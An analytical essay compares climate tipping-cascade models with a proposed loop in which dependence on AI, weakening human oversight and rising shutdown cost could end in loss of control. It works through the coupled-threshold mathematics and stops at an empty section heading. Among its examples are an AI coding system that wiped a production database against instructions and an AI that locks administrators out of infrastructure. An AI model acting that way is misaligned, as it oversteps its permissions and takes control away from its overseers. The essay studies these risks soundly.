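# Coupled variables and tipping cascades in the loss of control over AI

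## The proposed cascade and the concepts behind it

In a tipping cascade, one part of a system passes a threshold and causes or hastens the tipping of another part. Climate scientists apply the idea to ice sheets, forests and ocean currents. In one model run in *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025), the extra warming from the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet causes the West Antarctic ice sheet to collapse too. Some writers on AI risk now describe the loss of human control over AI in a similar way, as a process in which several safeguards slowly weaken and, as they do, weaken one another. Loss of control means, roughly, that people can no longer direct, correct or switch off AI systems whose actions matter to them.

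The proposed cascade is a loop with three links. As AI systems become more capable, organisations hand them more essential work and come to depend on them. The people who used to do that work leave or lose practice, so the organisation gets worse at noticing and correcting the systems' mistakes. Weaker oversight then makes a shutdown more disruptive, because nobody can tell which part is at fault and few people remain who could take over. Managers therefore put it off and build more work around the system, which increases dependence again. If the links are strong enough, the loop might carry a society past a point of no return earlier than any one link would alone. There is partial evidence for the links, but the point of no return is conjecture.

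### The three variables in one hospital

Dependence is how much essential work would fail or worsen if the AI systems went away. For example, a hypothetical hospital buys an AI system to read chest scans. In the first year, radiologists still read every scan and the system only sorts the queue, so losing it would make waits somewhat longer. Five years later, dependence is high because the system reads most scans alone, the hospital has left several radiology posts unfilled, and the emergency department plans its shifts around getting reports within minutes. Heavy use alone doesn't create high dependence. A hospital that wrote all its newsletters with AI could stop using it immediately without disrupting essential work.

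Oversight capacity is the ability of people and institutions to notice, understand and correct what AI systems do. A radiologist who reads scans every day may notice that an AI system has begun to miss a certain kind of fracture, work out that the errors started with a new scanner, and get the supplier to fix the problem. A colleague who approves two hundred reports a shift and has not read a raw scan for years may be unable to do any of this, despite still signing every report.

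Shutdown cost is the loss suffered if people switch off AI systems in use, in whole or in part. For the hospital, it includes late diagnoses, cancelled operations and the fees of temporary staff. It differs from dependence because it also varies with how long the disruption lasts and how much has to be switched off. Two hospitals might have the same number of unread scans on the first morning but different shutdown costs, because one has a neighbour ready to take over the scans within a day and the other needs six months to hire staff. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis, describes organisations that keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it but struggle to intervene because they have no workable alternative. Its remedies are fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures.

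Dependence and shutdown cost are closely related, so they are easy to conflate when measuring them. An analyst who measured dependence by the money lost in an outage would find a perfect link from dependence to shutdown cost, but only because both variables would be measuring the same thing.

### A ball on a tilting track

In a simple picture of tipping, a track has two hollows with a low hump between them. A ball lies in the left hollow, in oil so thick that the ball creeps rather than swings. Someone slowly tilts the track to the right. The tilt is the forcing, the outside pressure that drives a system towards its threshold. In the AI case, the forcing is rising capability.

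A slight tilt moves the ball a little way up the side of its hollow, and it rolls back when the track is level again. The slope there provides a stabilising feedback because it pushes against any displacement. Past the hump, the slope pushes the ball onwards, which is a reinforcing feedback. At some tilt the left hollow disappears and the ball creeps across to the right. That tilt is the tipping point, a threshold beyond which a small further push moves a system to a different state through its own feedbacks.

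The usual equation for such a system is

dx/dt = x − x³ + f

where x is the ball's position and f the tilt. On a level track (f = 0) the ball can rest at −1 or at +1. The left resting place vanishes when f reaches 2/(3√3), about 0.385, and the ball ends up near 1.15. Levelling the track does not bring it back; it merely settles at +1. To return it, someone has to tilt the track the other way, to −0.385. This need to reverse the forcing well past the original threshold is hysteresis. In the hospital it would mean that a return to the AI prices and abilities of five years ago does not restore the radiology department, because the radiologists have gone and new ones take years to train.

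The point of no return differs from the tipping point. It is the moment after which the people concerned can no longer restore control by any means available to them, so it depends on what those means are. If the person at the track can tilt it back to −0.2 at most, the equation implies that a ball can be brought back until it passes about x = 0.21. If the person could tilt the track back to −0.4, there would be no point of no return. The point of no return can also come before the tipping point if the tilt is increasing and nobody can stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly makes recovery from an AI-induced loss of control depend on having systems at every relevant level that can absorb failures, reset and rebuild.

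A tipping cascade needs at least two variables, connected so that when the first tips, it pushes the second closer to its own tipping point. This connection is called a coupling, which is an effect of one variable's state on another's behaviour. A coupling can also have the opposite effect and keep the second variable stable.

### Moving together, causing, tipping

Discussions of AI and human control often run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

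The weakest claim about coupling is that the variables move together. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) reports that in 2023 the best AI systems solved under 5% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and that they now solve well over 90% of a human-checked version. It infers that supervisors are losing their familiarity with the work at a similar pace. The inference may be right, but the scores measure only the AI systems. Even a measured decline in supervisors' familiarity could have a cause other than AI. The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that institutions and public reasoning were already in decline before large-scale delegation to AI, and cites the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy, which rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. If the essay is right, weak oversight may be part of why societies come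 to depend on AI.

Showing causation requires showing that changing one variable changes another. The hospital group could introduce the scan reader in randomly chosen departments and test all the radiologists' unaided reading a year later. A clear drop would establish one link, but only for those radiologists and that system.

Even a complete causal loop would not establish a threshold, because it may only amplify a push. Suppose a push raises dependence by 10 units, and the resulting changes in oversight and shutdown cost raise it by another 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total increase settles at 20 units, twice the original push, but the system has not tipped, and removing the push reverses the whole increase.

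The threshold claim is that interaction between the variables creates a tipping point or moves an existing one. The evidence would be a jump and a failure to recover along the same path. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models human capability and delegation to AI, and makes these its two testable predictions: a sudden break in human capability as AI performance rises, and an asymmetric recovery once the AI is gone.

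### Where the idea comes from

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts an "accumulative" hypothesis with the usual picture of a single decisive catastrophe. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's 2040 scenario, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have already weakened the economy and politics when an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, unrest spreads, and governments busy with their own crises cannot coordinate. Kasirzadeh argues that disruptions amplify each other as they spread, and that each one reduces the capacity for self-correction, so the next does more damage.

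Kasirzadeh calls the cyberattack "the tipping point". On the tilted track, the cyberattack would be a knock to the ball, and the tipping point would be the degree of prior erosion at which a knock of that size is enough to dislodge it. The distinction matters for prevention because guarding against one trigger does not make the hollow any deeper. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed. This makes it credible that shocks now travel further, but gives much less support to the claim that recovery becomes impossible.

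Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control over AI without a triggering event. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that need shrinks and people lose influence. They compare the result to states that can ignore their citizens because they live on oil revenue. Growing dependence on AI therefore also makes institutions less dependent on people.

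Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not keep each other in check, because the channels between them carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence, and relieving a problem in one system can create a problem in another. For example, a government that supports jobless citizens out of AI profits no longer needs their taxes, so the citizens lose leverage over the state just as they come to rely on it. In another of their loops, which is closer to the hospital example, firms and workers who expect automation stop investing in human skills, which makes the automation more likely. They conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. However, they list the location of any "key thresholds or tipping points" as an open research question, so their conclusion about irreversibility rests on argument and not on a derived threshold.

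The most exact statement of the interaction claim is in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), which argues that AI will cause several harms and that together these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. This is mainly because some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with the others. Inequality can breed unrest, repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid did to British health services, insulated elites may not act, and disinformation makes agreement harder. Still, two harms could do 10 units of damage each alone and 30 together while the damage rises smoothly, without a tipping point.

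Bales acknowledges in a footnote that interactions can also reduce harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation, but sets such cases aside to study how things could go badly wrong. In another footnote, Bales finds feedback loops most worrying when the intensification fades slowly, or not at all, from one cycle to the next. For example, if each round returned nine tenths of the last instead of half, a push of 10 would grow to a total of 100. If each round returned the full amount, the total would grow without limit.

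All these accounts are largely verbal. Kasirzadeh omits the mathematics of sudden transitions as too technical for the paper and leaves dynamic models of the feedbacks to future work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also calls for a formal framework for gradual disempowerment, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for their treatment of mechanism.

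### What kind of ending

"Loss of control" covers anything from a nuisance to extinction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to put a price on. They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm and is easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, which they take from an American government threshold for national-level events. One real case is a coding system that wiped a production database after instructions to change nothing.
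- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure; people eventually pull the systems offline, and recovery is slow.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and maximally severe. The remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction.

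The cascade does not fit this scheme well. A cascade that halts before the point of no return would be at most a bounded loss of control, however much the shutdown cost. One that passes that point would be as permanent as strict loss of control, but might do little visible damage for years, while the hospital, like every other hospital, kept producing its reports. Stix and colleagues rate scenarios on severity and persistence, but they use the same economic estimate for both, so their graph has no place for a loss that is permanent but does little visible damage. They also exclude human disempowerment because its nature is uncertain. They warn, however, that loss of control may be a "creeping problem", with no clear moment at which it happened.

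### Whether anyone has modelled the chain

No known published model combined dependence, oversight capacity and shutdown cost in one system as of late 2026, though several came close.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes the chain closest in outline to the proposed cascade. It runs from delegation to atrophied human capacity, then to increasingly infeasible resistance, and finally to lock-in. Sahoo proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which rebuilding human expertise would take so much investment that institutions would rationally decline to do it. This investment is related to, but distinct from, the loss from switching machines off. Sahoo leaves open, as a research question, where the threshold lies for any real system.

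*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) covers the link from automation to oversight. Automating routine work removes the junior jobs in which people become experts, so fewer people are later able to verify what the machines do. In the paper's model, human supervision is dynamically unstable, though the paper adds that this instability does not necessarily mean collapse.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, also propose a loop of three variables, but theirs are human cognition, data quality and model capability. They call their model conceptual and report a critical level of reliance on AI beyond which the healthy state loses its stability. The equations they simulate do not support this threshold. At any fixed level of reliance the equations are linear, so they have a single equilibrium, which is stable at every positive level of reliance. The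 simulation can show a steep decline, but not hysteresis or a shift to a second equilibrium.

*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, 2026) models a true fold, the kind of threshold the ball meets. It compares the variety of behaviour that overseers can tell apart with the variety that the AI system displays. Staff turnover and drifting standards erode oversight at a rate μ, and investment makes up the loss. Oversight erodes faster if it falls short of the behaviour it has to cover. Once this extra erosion exceeds roughly 4μκ, where κ is the width of the transition relative to the variety of behaviour, two stable states become possible, one with working oversight and one without. If ordinary decay is 10% a year and κ is 0.05, both invented figures, that threshold is an extra 2% a year. Rebuilding oversight after it collapses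 takes far more investment than maintaining it would have. But the model's only variables are capability and oversight, so it leaves out dependence and shutdown cost. Li and Lu also know of no deployed system that anyone has measured in the region where capability takes hold and oversight fails.

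## Interacting tipping elements in climate science, and what carries over

The best-known model of a climate tipping cascade can be written on one line. Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*, linked four parts of the climate in a network, tried levels of warming up to 8°C above the pre-industrial average, and recorded which parts tipped and which caused others to tip. They did not know any of the thresholds or link strengths precisely. Anyone modelling a cascade in AI would know even less about its thresholds and links, so it helps to see which of the paper's results come from the interactions and which from the assumptions.

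### Four elements and seven links

Two of the elements are ice sheets. As the Greenland Ice Sheet melts, its surface drops to lower, warmer altitudes, where it melts faster. Much of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground below sea level that slopes down inland, so a retreat that starts at the edge can keep itself going. The third element is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation ("the Atlantic circulation" from here on), which carries warm, salty water north until it sinks. The salt helps make the water dense enough to sink, so a slower circulation brings less salt and slows further. The fourth element, the Amazon rainforest, produces much of its own rain, so losing trees leaves less rain for those that remain.

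In the model, each element obeys the equation of the ball on the tilting track, with global warming as the tilt. Wunderling and colleagues took the thresholds and tipping times from earlier research:

| Element | Threshold (°C above pre-industrial) | Time to tip at 4°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland Ice Sheet | 0.8–3.2 | 4,900 years |
| West Antarctic Ice Sheet | 0.8–5.5 | 2,400 years |
| Atlantic circulation | 3.5–6.0 | 300 years |
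| Amazon rainforest | 3.5–4.5 | 50 years |

Seven links connect the four tipping elements, and three are strong. Meltwater from Greenland dilutes the North Atlantic and weakens the circulation. A collapsed circulation carries less heat north, which cools Greenland and stabilises its ice. Greenland's melt also raises the sea level around West Antarctica, which can loosen the ice from the ground it rests on. Two weaker links are also destabilising. West Antarctic melt raises the sea level around Greenland, and a collapsed circulation leaves more heat in the Southern Ocean, next to the West Antarctic ice. The direction of the effect is unclear for the last two links, from West Antarctica to the Atlantic circulation and from the circulation to the Amazon.

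### Where the link strengths came from

The strengths come from *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, for which Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) gave a computer questionnaire to 52 scientists between October 2005 and April 2006. It covered the same four elements and El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and defined an end state for each. The Amazon, for example, would count as tipped once at least half of its area had become seasonal forest, savannah or grassland. The experts gave a lower and an upper probability of triggering each change under three ranges of warming, then assessed how the tipping of one element would alter the probability for another. Their answers imply that a tipped Greenland would multiply the probability of an Atlantic collapse by between 1 and 10.

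The experts were very unsure. Nine of the 52 declined to give probabilities, which left between 10 and 16 respondents for each element, and a third of the respondents' intervals covered at least half of the range from 0 to 1. Even so, Kriegler and colleagues used the lower ends of these intervals to derive a probability of at least 16% that one or more of the five elements would tip at 2–4°C of warming above 2000 levels, and at least 56% above 4°C.

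Wunderling and colleagues converted each of these factors into a push on the downstream element. For the link from Greenland to the Atlantic, they drew a number between 1 and 10 and scaled it by an overall interaction strength, which ran from 0 (no coupling) to 1 (coupling as important as an element's own dynamics). They tried each of the two unclear links as destabilising, stabilising and absent, giving nine versions of the network. They ran each version with 100 draws of the thresholds and link strengths, at 81 temperatures and 51 interaction strengths, for a total of about 3.7 million runs. Each run covered at least 98,000 simulated years, so that even the ice could reach equilibrium.

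### What the runs showed

With warming of up to 2°C, at least one element tipped in 61% of the runs. Interactions have almost no effect on this figure. If the two ice-sheet thresholds are drawn independently from the ranges in the table, with no coupling, at least one falls below 2°C about 63% of the time. When Wunderling and colleagues kept only the runs with an interaction strength of 0.1 or less, the share with at least one tipped element was still 61%.

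The interactions affect how many elements tip together. Wunderling and colleagues counted a cascade whenever an extra 0.1°C of warming tipped two or more elements. The next table gives the percentage of runs by the number of elements that tipped together, again for warming of up to 2°C:

| Highest interaction strength included | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22 | 21 | 15 | 3 |
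| 0.5 | 31 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 42 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 56 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Cascades occurred in 39% of runs over the full range of strengths, but in only 5% when the range stopped at 0.1. Nobody knows which range is closest to the real climate, so the model cannot be used to estimate the probability of a cascade.

Coupling also changed the effective thresholds, the warming levels at which elements tip when the influence of the others is included. At full coupling strength, the average threshold fell by about 2.75°C for the Atlantic circulation, 1.2°C for West Antarctica and 0.5°C for the Amazon. Greenland's tended to rise, because a weaker circulation cools it. For the Atlantic and West Antarctica, nearly all of the fall came between strengths of 0 and 0.2, which follows from the model's equation. At a strength of 0.2, the strongest permitted link gives the Atlantic circulation a push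 of 0.4 from a fully tipped Greenland. A push of 0.385 is enough to tip an element, so the circulation would collapse even if warming had no direct effect on it. Four fifths of the sampled strengths are above 0.2.

### Why ice starts cascades and the ocean passes them on

Greenland started up to 65% of the cascades, West Antarctica 23% and the Atlantic circulation 13%. The ice sheets usually tip first because their thresholds are the lowest. The Atlantic circulation seldom starts a cascade, since it takes at least 3.5°C of warming to tip on its own, but five of the seven links begin or end there. It receives meltwater from both hemispheres and redistributes heat between them, so a disturbance at one pole can reach the other through it. The Amazon never started a cascade because it has no outgoing link in the model.

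These roles follow fairly directly from the threshold ranges and the links between the elements, and different links could change them. Wunderling and colleagues tested this by adding El Niño as a fifth element in 11 million further runs. Greenland's share fell to 40%, West Antarctica's rose to 28%, and the Atlantic circulation started only 5% of cascades but still passed many on. The pattern therefore held under at least one change to the network.

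The elements that tip first are also the slowest to change. An ice sheet that has passed its threshold may take thousands of years to disappear, and its meltwater reaches the ocean over the same period. Wunderling and colleagues therefore describe their cascades as long-term consequences that present emissions may commit the planet to, and warn against reading them as short-term projections.

### The picture since 2021

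*Climate tipping point interactions and cascades* (Wunderling, von der Heydt and colleagues, 2024), a later review, covers more of the climate and draws on physical studies of each link. It classes 13 of 19 links as destabilising, 2 as stabilising and 4 as unclear. The reviewers could not rule out cascades over centuries to millennia at 1.5–2.0°C of warming, or faster ones above 2°C. They consider a runaway shift to a "hothouse" climate within the next few centuries implausible.

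The review also describes past events that look like cascades. During the last ice age, the ice sheet over North America repeatedly released huge numbers of icebergs, in what geologists call Heinrich events. The melting ice freshened the North Atlantic, the circulation weakened or collapsed, and savannah spread into the northern Amazon. This order, from ice to ocean to forest, is consistent with the 2021 model, although the ice sheet is a different one. The evidence on the Amazon is mixed, however. During a dry period several thousand years ago, the forest seems to have withstood rainfall as low as climate models project for this century, but it did not face the added stress of deforestation and present-day warming.

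Further study has complicated the link from the Atlantic circulation to the Amazon, and the single arrow marked "unclear" covers opposite effects in different places. If the circulation collapsed, the tropical rain belt would move south, drying the northern Amazon and bringing more rain to the southern part. The southern forest generates most of the basin's recycled rain, so extra rain there might help stabilise the whole forest. An observational study by Högner and colleagues (2025) also points to a stabilising effect in the south.

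Jacques-Dumas and Dijkstra (2026), in *Quantification of the cascading tipping probability from the AMOC to the Amazon*, estimated how likely this cascade is. They coupled a five-box model of the Atlantic circulation to a model of tree cover driven by rainfall, seasonal water shortage and wildfire. They tuned both to a collapse simulated in a large climate model. Because ordinary simulation might never produce such a rare event, they used an algorithm that favours runs heading towards it and corrects the probabilities afterwards. They found that a shift to degraded forest in north-western Brazil within 200 years is very unlikely and can happen only after the Atlantic circulation has collapsed.

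The probability of a cascade can be low even when the coupling is strong. If, to use invented numbers, the circulation collapsed in 1% of runs and the forest tipped in half of those, the cascade would have a probability of only 0.5%. Jacques-Dumas and Dijkstra also held the average inflow of fresh water constant and let random fluctuations cause the collapse, so their estimate leaves out growing pressure from warming and is not a forecast for a warming world.

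Other recent work suggests that leaving out interactions can badly distort results. In Carbon Brief's *Exploring the risks of ‘cascading’ tipping points in a warming world* (2025), researchers who work with the four-element model report that ignoring the links between Greenland and the Atlantic circulation can change the expected number of tipped elements by more than a factor of two. In *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements*, Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss (2026) modelled eight elements and El Niño up to 2350. They too found that interactions mostly destabilise the climate, but the effects are most noticeable after 2100 and under high emissions.

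### What interactions do to the timing of emission cuts

In *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016) added five tipping elements, with interactions taken from the Kriegler survey, to a model of the economy and the climate. In the model, a sensible planner sets emissions without knowing when any element will tip. The social cost of carbon, which is the money value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, rose from $15 to $116 a tonne once they included the interacting tipping points and realistic attitudes to risk. The best policy in the model was an immediate, very large effort that ended emissions by mid-century and kept warming below 1.5°C.

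The interactions account for only part of that rise, since attitudes to risk matter too. But the interactions strengthen the case for acting early, because preventing the first element from tipping also protects the elements it affects. If an element does tip, the others become more likely to follow and the cost of each further tonne emitted jumps. The dollar figures deserve less trust than this reasoning. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, regard the economic effects of tipping points as even more uncertain than their size, probability and interactions.

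### Objections and replies

One objection to the survey is that it is two decades old and its answers may be biased. Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who volunteered may worry about tipping points more than their colleagues do, and that people asked about a specific disaster may give it some probability merely because it was mentioned. They rely on the lower probability values because an expert with doubts could set those at zero. They also defend surveys as a way to gather knowledge for decisions that cannot wait for better data. This is a fair reason to ask experts, but their answers are still not measurements, and the 2024 review calls for a new survey.

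A more damaging criticism is that the 2021 model uses the survey's numbers to represent the wrong quantity. The experts estimated how many times more probable one collapse would become after another, but the model treats each estimate as the strength of a physical effect. A tenfold increase might take a probability from 0.1% to 1%, yet in the model a factor of 10 can tip the Atlantic circulation by itself. Bara and colleagues make this criticism, and one of them, Wunderling, also worked on the 2021 model. Their own model applies the factors to probabilities, as the experts intended. Interactions still destabilise the climate overall in that model, so this conclusion does not depend on treating the factors as physical strengths.

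The equations are also very simple. Jacques-Dumas and Dijkstra object that earlier estimates assumed the same double-hollow shape for every element and a linear effect between them, whereas they start from physical processes. The 2024 review adds that models without geography may predict too many tipping points, because a real forest can change patch by patch and settle in an intermediate state. Wunderling and colleagues defend the shape by citing more detailed models and ancient climate records that point to alternative stable states in each of the four elements. They defend the simplicity on the grounds that a full climate model could not run millions of cases over thousands of years, and they describe their model as a way to generate hypotheses that can be tested with full climate models.

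The four-element network leaves out permafrost, sea ice, coral reefs and the monsoons. Wunderling and colleagues reply that their approach is conservative, because several of the missing interactions are destabilising. The later finding of 13 destabilising links and 2 stabilising ones gives this some support. But a count of links doesn't measure their strength, and one of the two stabilising links, from the Atlantic circulation to Greenland, is among the strongest in the 2021 model.

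### What AI lacks

Fresh water is always lighter than salt water, so the climate modellers could be confident from the start that Greenland's melt weakens the Atlantic circulation, even though they could not say by how much. No such law determines how dependence on AI affects oversight. In the hypothetical hospital, the effect would depend on hiring, training rules and the supplier's contract, and another hospital might use the time its AI system saves to check the system more carefully.

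Climate researchers had separate evidence that each element has its own tipping point. For dependence on AI, oversight capacity and shutdown cost, there is at most theoretical evidence of one, such as the fold in Li and Lu's model of oversight. The loop linking these variables might be a cascade between tipping elements, a single loop that tips as a whole, or an amplifier with no threshold.

AI also has no counterpart to the Heinrich events. No society has yet passed through the proposed sequence, so there is no record to check its order or speed against. Evidence from older kinds of automation can show whether people lose skills they stop using, but that is relevant to only one step in the sequence.

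The forcing is even harder to carry over to AI. Scientists can state the thresholds of ice, ocean and forest in degrees of global temperature, a single measured quantity, but "rising capability" has no such scale. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies the mathematics of tipping to AI and acknowledges that what the control parameter represents is "an open matter of debate". Perrier's candidates include computing power, data, the power or agency of a system, and the intensity of attacks on it. These can move in different directions. For example, a company might train a more capable model on less computing power while attacks on it increase. Without a common scale, there is no unit for measuring whether coupling brings the AI threshold forward.

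Perrier's main result is that, near a threshold, the probability of extreme losses is effectively the probability of crossing it. The paper contains no data, and the proof assumes that the system's new state grows without limit right at the threshold. In the example meant to illustrate the result, the new state starts from zero at the threshold and grows with the square root of the distance beyond it. A small crossing would therefore do little damage, so the result doesn't hold for that example.

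The links in the AI chain are human choices, so publishing an estimate of their strength could change it. A hospital manager who reads about the loop might keep two radiologists reading scans unaided, which would weaken the link that the forecast relied on. Another might conclude that dependence is inevitable and hurry to sign a contract before prices rise. In climate models, by contrast, human choices enter mostly through emissions and leave the physical links unchanged, and an ice sheet does not respond to a published forecast of its collapse.

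In Cai, Lenton and Lontzek's model, the planner is outside the climate system and can still cut emissions after the first element has tipped. In the proposed AI cascade, oversight capacity itself declines, so waiting for more information could do more harm than it does in their model. The argument for acting early would then be stronger for AI than for climate if the loop exists, but we can't establish that from the climate work.

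Milkoreit (2023), in *Social tipping points everywhere?*, warned that researchers were overusing the idea of a social tipping point. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* recounts that the term began with observations of abrupt social change and later spread to climate science. Now that it is being applied to society again, it suggests a physical precision that most social cases do not justify. The use of AI at work, for instance, may rise rapidly in step with falling prices, without crossing any threshold.

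### What carries over

The methods of climate tipping research carry over to AI better than its numbers do. An AI modeller could likewise run a model across every plausible strength and direction of each link, including stabilising links, and publish the results separately for weak and strong coupling. A single figure would have hidden the eightfold difference in how often cascades occurred in the table of cascade sizes.

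A survey in the style of Kriegler and colleagues is also possible, if it defines its end states as strictly as theirs did. "Loss of oversight" is too vague to assign a probability to. Experts could judge, and a drill could check, a statement such as "Fewer than half of the country's hospitals could read their urgent scans within a day if their AI systems failed." The experts would then have to estimate how much more likely this becomes once an equally definite measure of dependence passes a stated level, and modelers would have to treat the answer as a ratio of probabilities.

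## How coupling shifts a threshold

The equation for the ball on the tilting track is enough to show what one tipping element can do to another. Each element now needs its own tilt, which the equation calls c:

dx/dt = x − x³ + c

As before, the element rests near x = −1 when intact and near x = +1 when tipped. As c increases to about 0.385, the intact resting point rises to x = −1/√3, or about −0.577. The element then tips, moving to about x = 1.155.

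### One element pushing another

Suppose one element influences a second and nothing flows back. The first element is upstream and keeps its equation. The second is downstream and gains a term:

dx₂/dt = x₂ − x₂³ + c₂ + d(x₁ + 1)/2

Here d is the strength of the coupling. The new term is zero when the first element is at −1 and equals d when it is at +1. Wunderling and colleagues used the same form in their climate model. The term acts on the second element just as extra tilt would, so the second element tips when c₂ and the term add up to 0.385. Its effective threshold is therefore 0.385 − d(x₁ + 1)/2.

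Suppose d = 0.2 and the two forcings vary separately. When the first element is about to tip, its push on the second is 0.042, and the second tips at a forcing of about 0.343. Once the first has tipped, the push is 0.215 and the second tips at about 0.169, less than half its original threshold. Most of the shift comes from the first element's jump rather than its slow drift beforehand.

When c₁ rises slowly past 0.385 while c₂ stays fixed, the first element tips. If c₂ is between 0.169 and 0.343, this also tips the second. *Coupled catastrophes* (Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza, 2014) calls this range the synchronising window, and it widens in proportion to d. Below 0.169, the second element does not tip with the first, and c₁ must rise much further to tip it. At c₂ = 0.15, c₁ would have to reach about 1.1, nearly three times the first element's threshold.

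Klose, Wunderling and colleagues (2021), in *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?*, call the case inside the window a domino cascade and the case that needs further forcing a two-phase cascade. The difference matters for intervention because limiting the forcing after the first collapse can still prevent the second in a two-phase cascade, whereas in a domino cascade the second is already inevitable, though slightly delayed. Klose and colleagues also describe a joint cascade, in which both elements are so close to their thresholds that they collapse together in no clear order.

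### When both elements face the same forcing

Rising AI capability would affect dependence, oversight and shutdown cost at once, so a shared forcing is more realistic than separate ones. If two identical elements share one forcing and d is still 0.2, the second tips at about 0.355, only 8% below its uncoupled threshold of 0.385. The first element has not yet tipped at that point and has only drifted to about −0.70, so it gives the second a push of 0.03. The first then tips at 0.385, as it would have done alone.

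In a one-way chain, even strong coupling never moves the first element's threshold, because nothing downstream appears in that element's equation. In this example, the coupling does not make the complete collapse happen earlier either, since both elements have tipped by 0.385 with or without the link.

The result is very different if the second element is more resistant. Suppose it receives only half of the shared forcing, so that alone it would not tip until the forcing reached 0.770. With d = 0.2, the first element tips at 0.385 as before, and the second follows at once, because its share of the forcing (0.192) is already above its lowered threshold of 0.169. The coupling has halved the forcing needed for a complete collapse, and its effect is greatest on an element that would otherwise have outlasted the others.

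The first element's threshold shifts only if a later element affects it in return. With a link of 0.2 in each direction, two identical elements tip together at 0.344, about 11% lower than either would alone. In the AI chain, the return link runs from shutdown cost to dependence. Without that link, growing dependence might still make oversight fail sooner, but nothing later in the chain could make dependence itself tip sooner.

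An element that tips can also affect the first element indirectly, by changing the forcing. In *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model*, global temperature depends on the state of the tipping elements, so each one that tips can alter the forcing on all of them. An AI counterpart might be revenue from dependent customers, which pays for more capable systems.

The order in which elements tip does not reliably show which one influences the other. In the shared-forcing example, the downstream element tips first, although it has no effect on the upstream one. *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2026) finds the same order under strong coupling when the forcing acts on the upstream element alone, and warns that an observer could easily mistake the effect for the cause. Elements can also tip in sequence without influencing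 each other, and *Tipping points and cascading transitions* notes that some researchers call this a cascade too.

### How strong the link has to be

A weak link may pass on nothing. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a review, makes the general point that the tipping of one element is not enough for a cascade if the coupling is weak. Krönke, Wunderling and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks*, give a formula for the minimum. For a downstream element with no forcing of its own, the critical coupling strength is

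d_c = r_crit / (x₊ − x₋)

where r_crit is the element's threshold and x₊ − x₋ is how far the upstream element moves when it tips. They place the two states at 0 and 1 and report a critical strength of 0.183, though the parameters they list give 0.192. On the track used here, that is a d of 0.385. An upstream element that has only just tipped overshoots +1 slightly, so 0.357 is enough.

The example in Ritchie and colleagues gives a similar answer. They raise the upstream forcing to twice its threshold and let only the coupling act on the downstream element. The weakest coupling that produces a cascade is then about 0.51 in their units, or 0.34 in those used here. By their equations, the downstream element passes its threshold first only if the coupling is above about 1.8.

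Larger networks can be more fragile than a single pair. Krönke and colleagues built random networks of tipping elements, tipped one element, and counted how many others followed. Cascades began at coupling strengths of little more than 0.1 in their units, well below the critical value for a pair. At coupling strengths in the middle of the transition, a cascade usually either stopped almost immediately or tipped nearly every element it could reach. In a network built from data on how moisture moves between parts of the Amazon, cascades began at about 0.08. Krönke and colleagues gave every link the same strength, so this result is useful for comparing patterns of connection but is weak evidence about the real forest.

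They trace the extra fragility mainly to feed-forward loops, in which one element affects another both directly and through a third. The AI chain has this pattern if dependence raises shutdown cost both directly and by weakening oversight. With three elements on the track and no separate forcing on the last two, adding the indirect route lowers the critical strength from 0.357 to about 0.317. The reduction is modest because the indirect route passes on only the middle element's small movement.

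Influences may also combine in ways that pairwise links can't represent. *Effect of higher-order interactions on tipping cascades on complex networks* (2025) adds terms in which three elements interact at once, and cascades then occur at lower coupling strengths than with pairwise links alone. In the hypothetical hospital, an outage might be manageable if the AI system read most scans but the radiologists had stayed in practice, or if they were out of practice but the system read few scans. The trouble would come from both conditions together, and a model that estimated the two effects separately and added them would miss it.

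### Signs, states and the choice of zero

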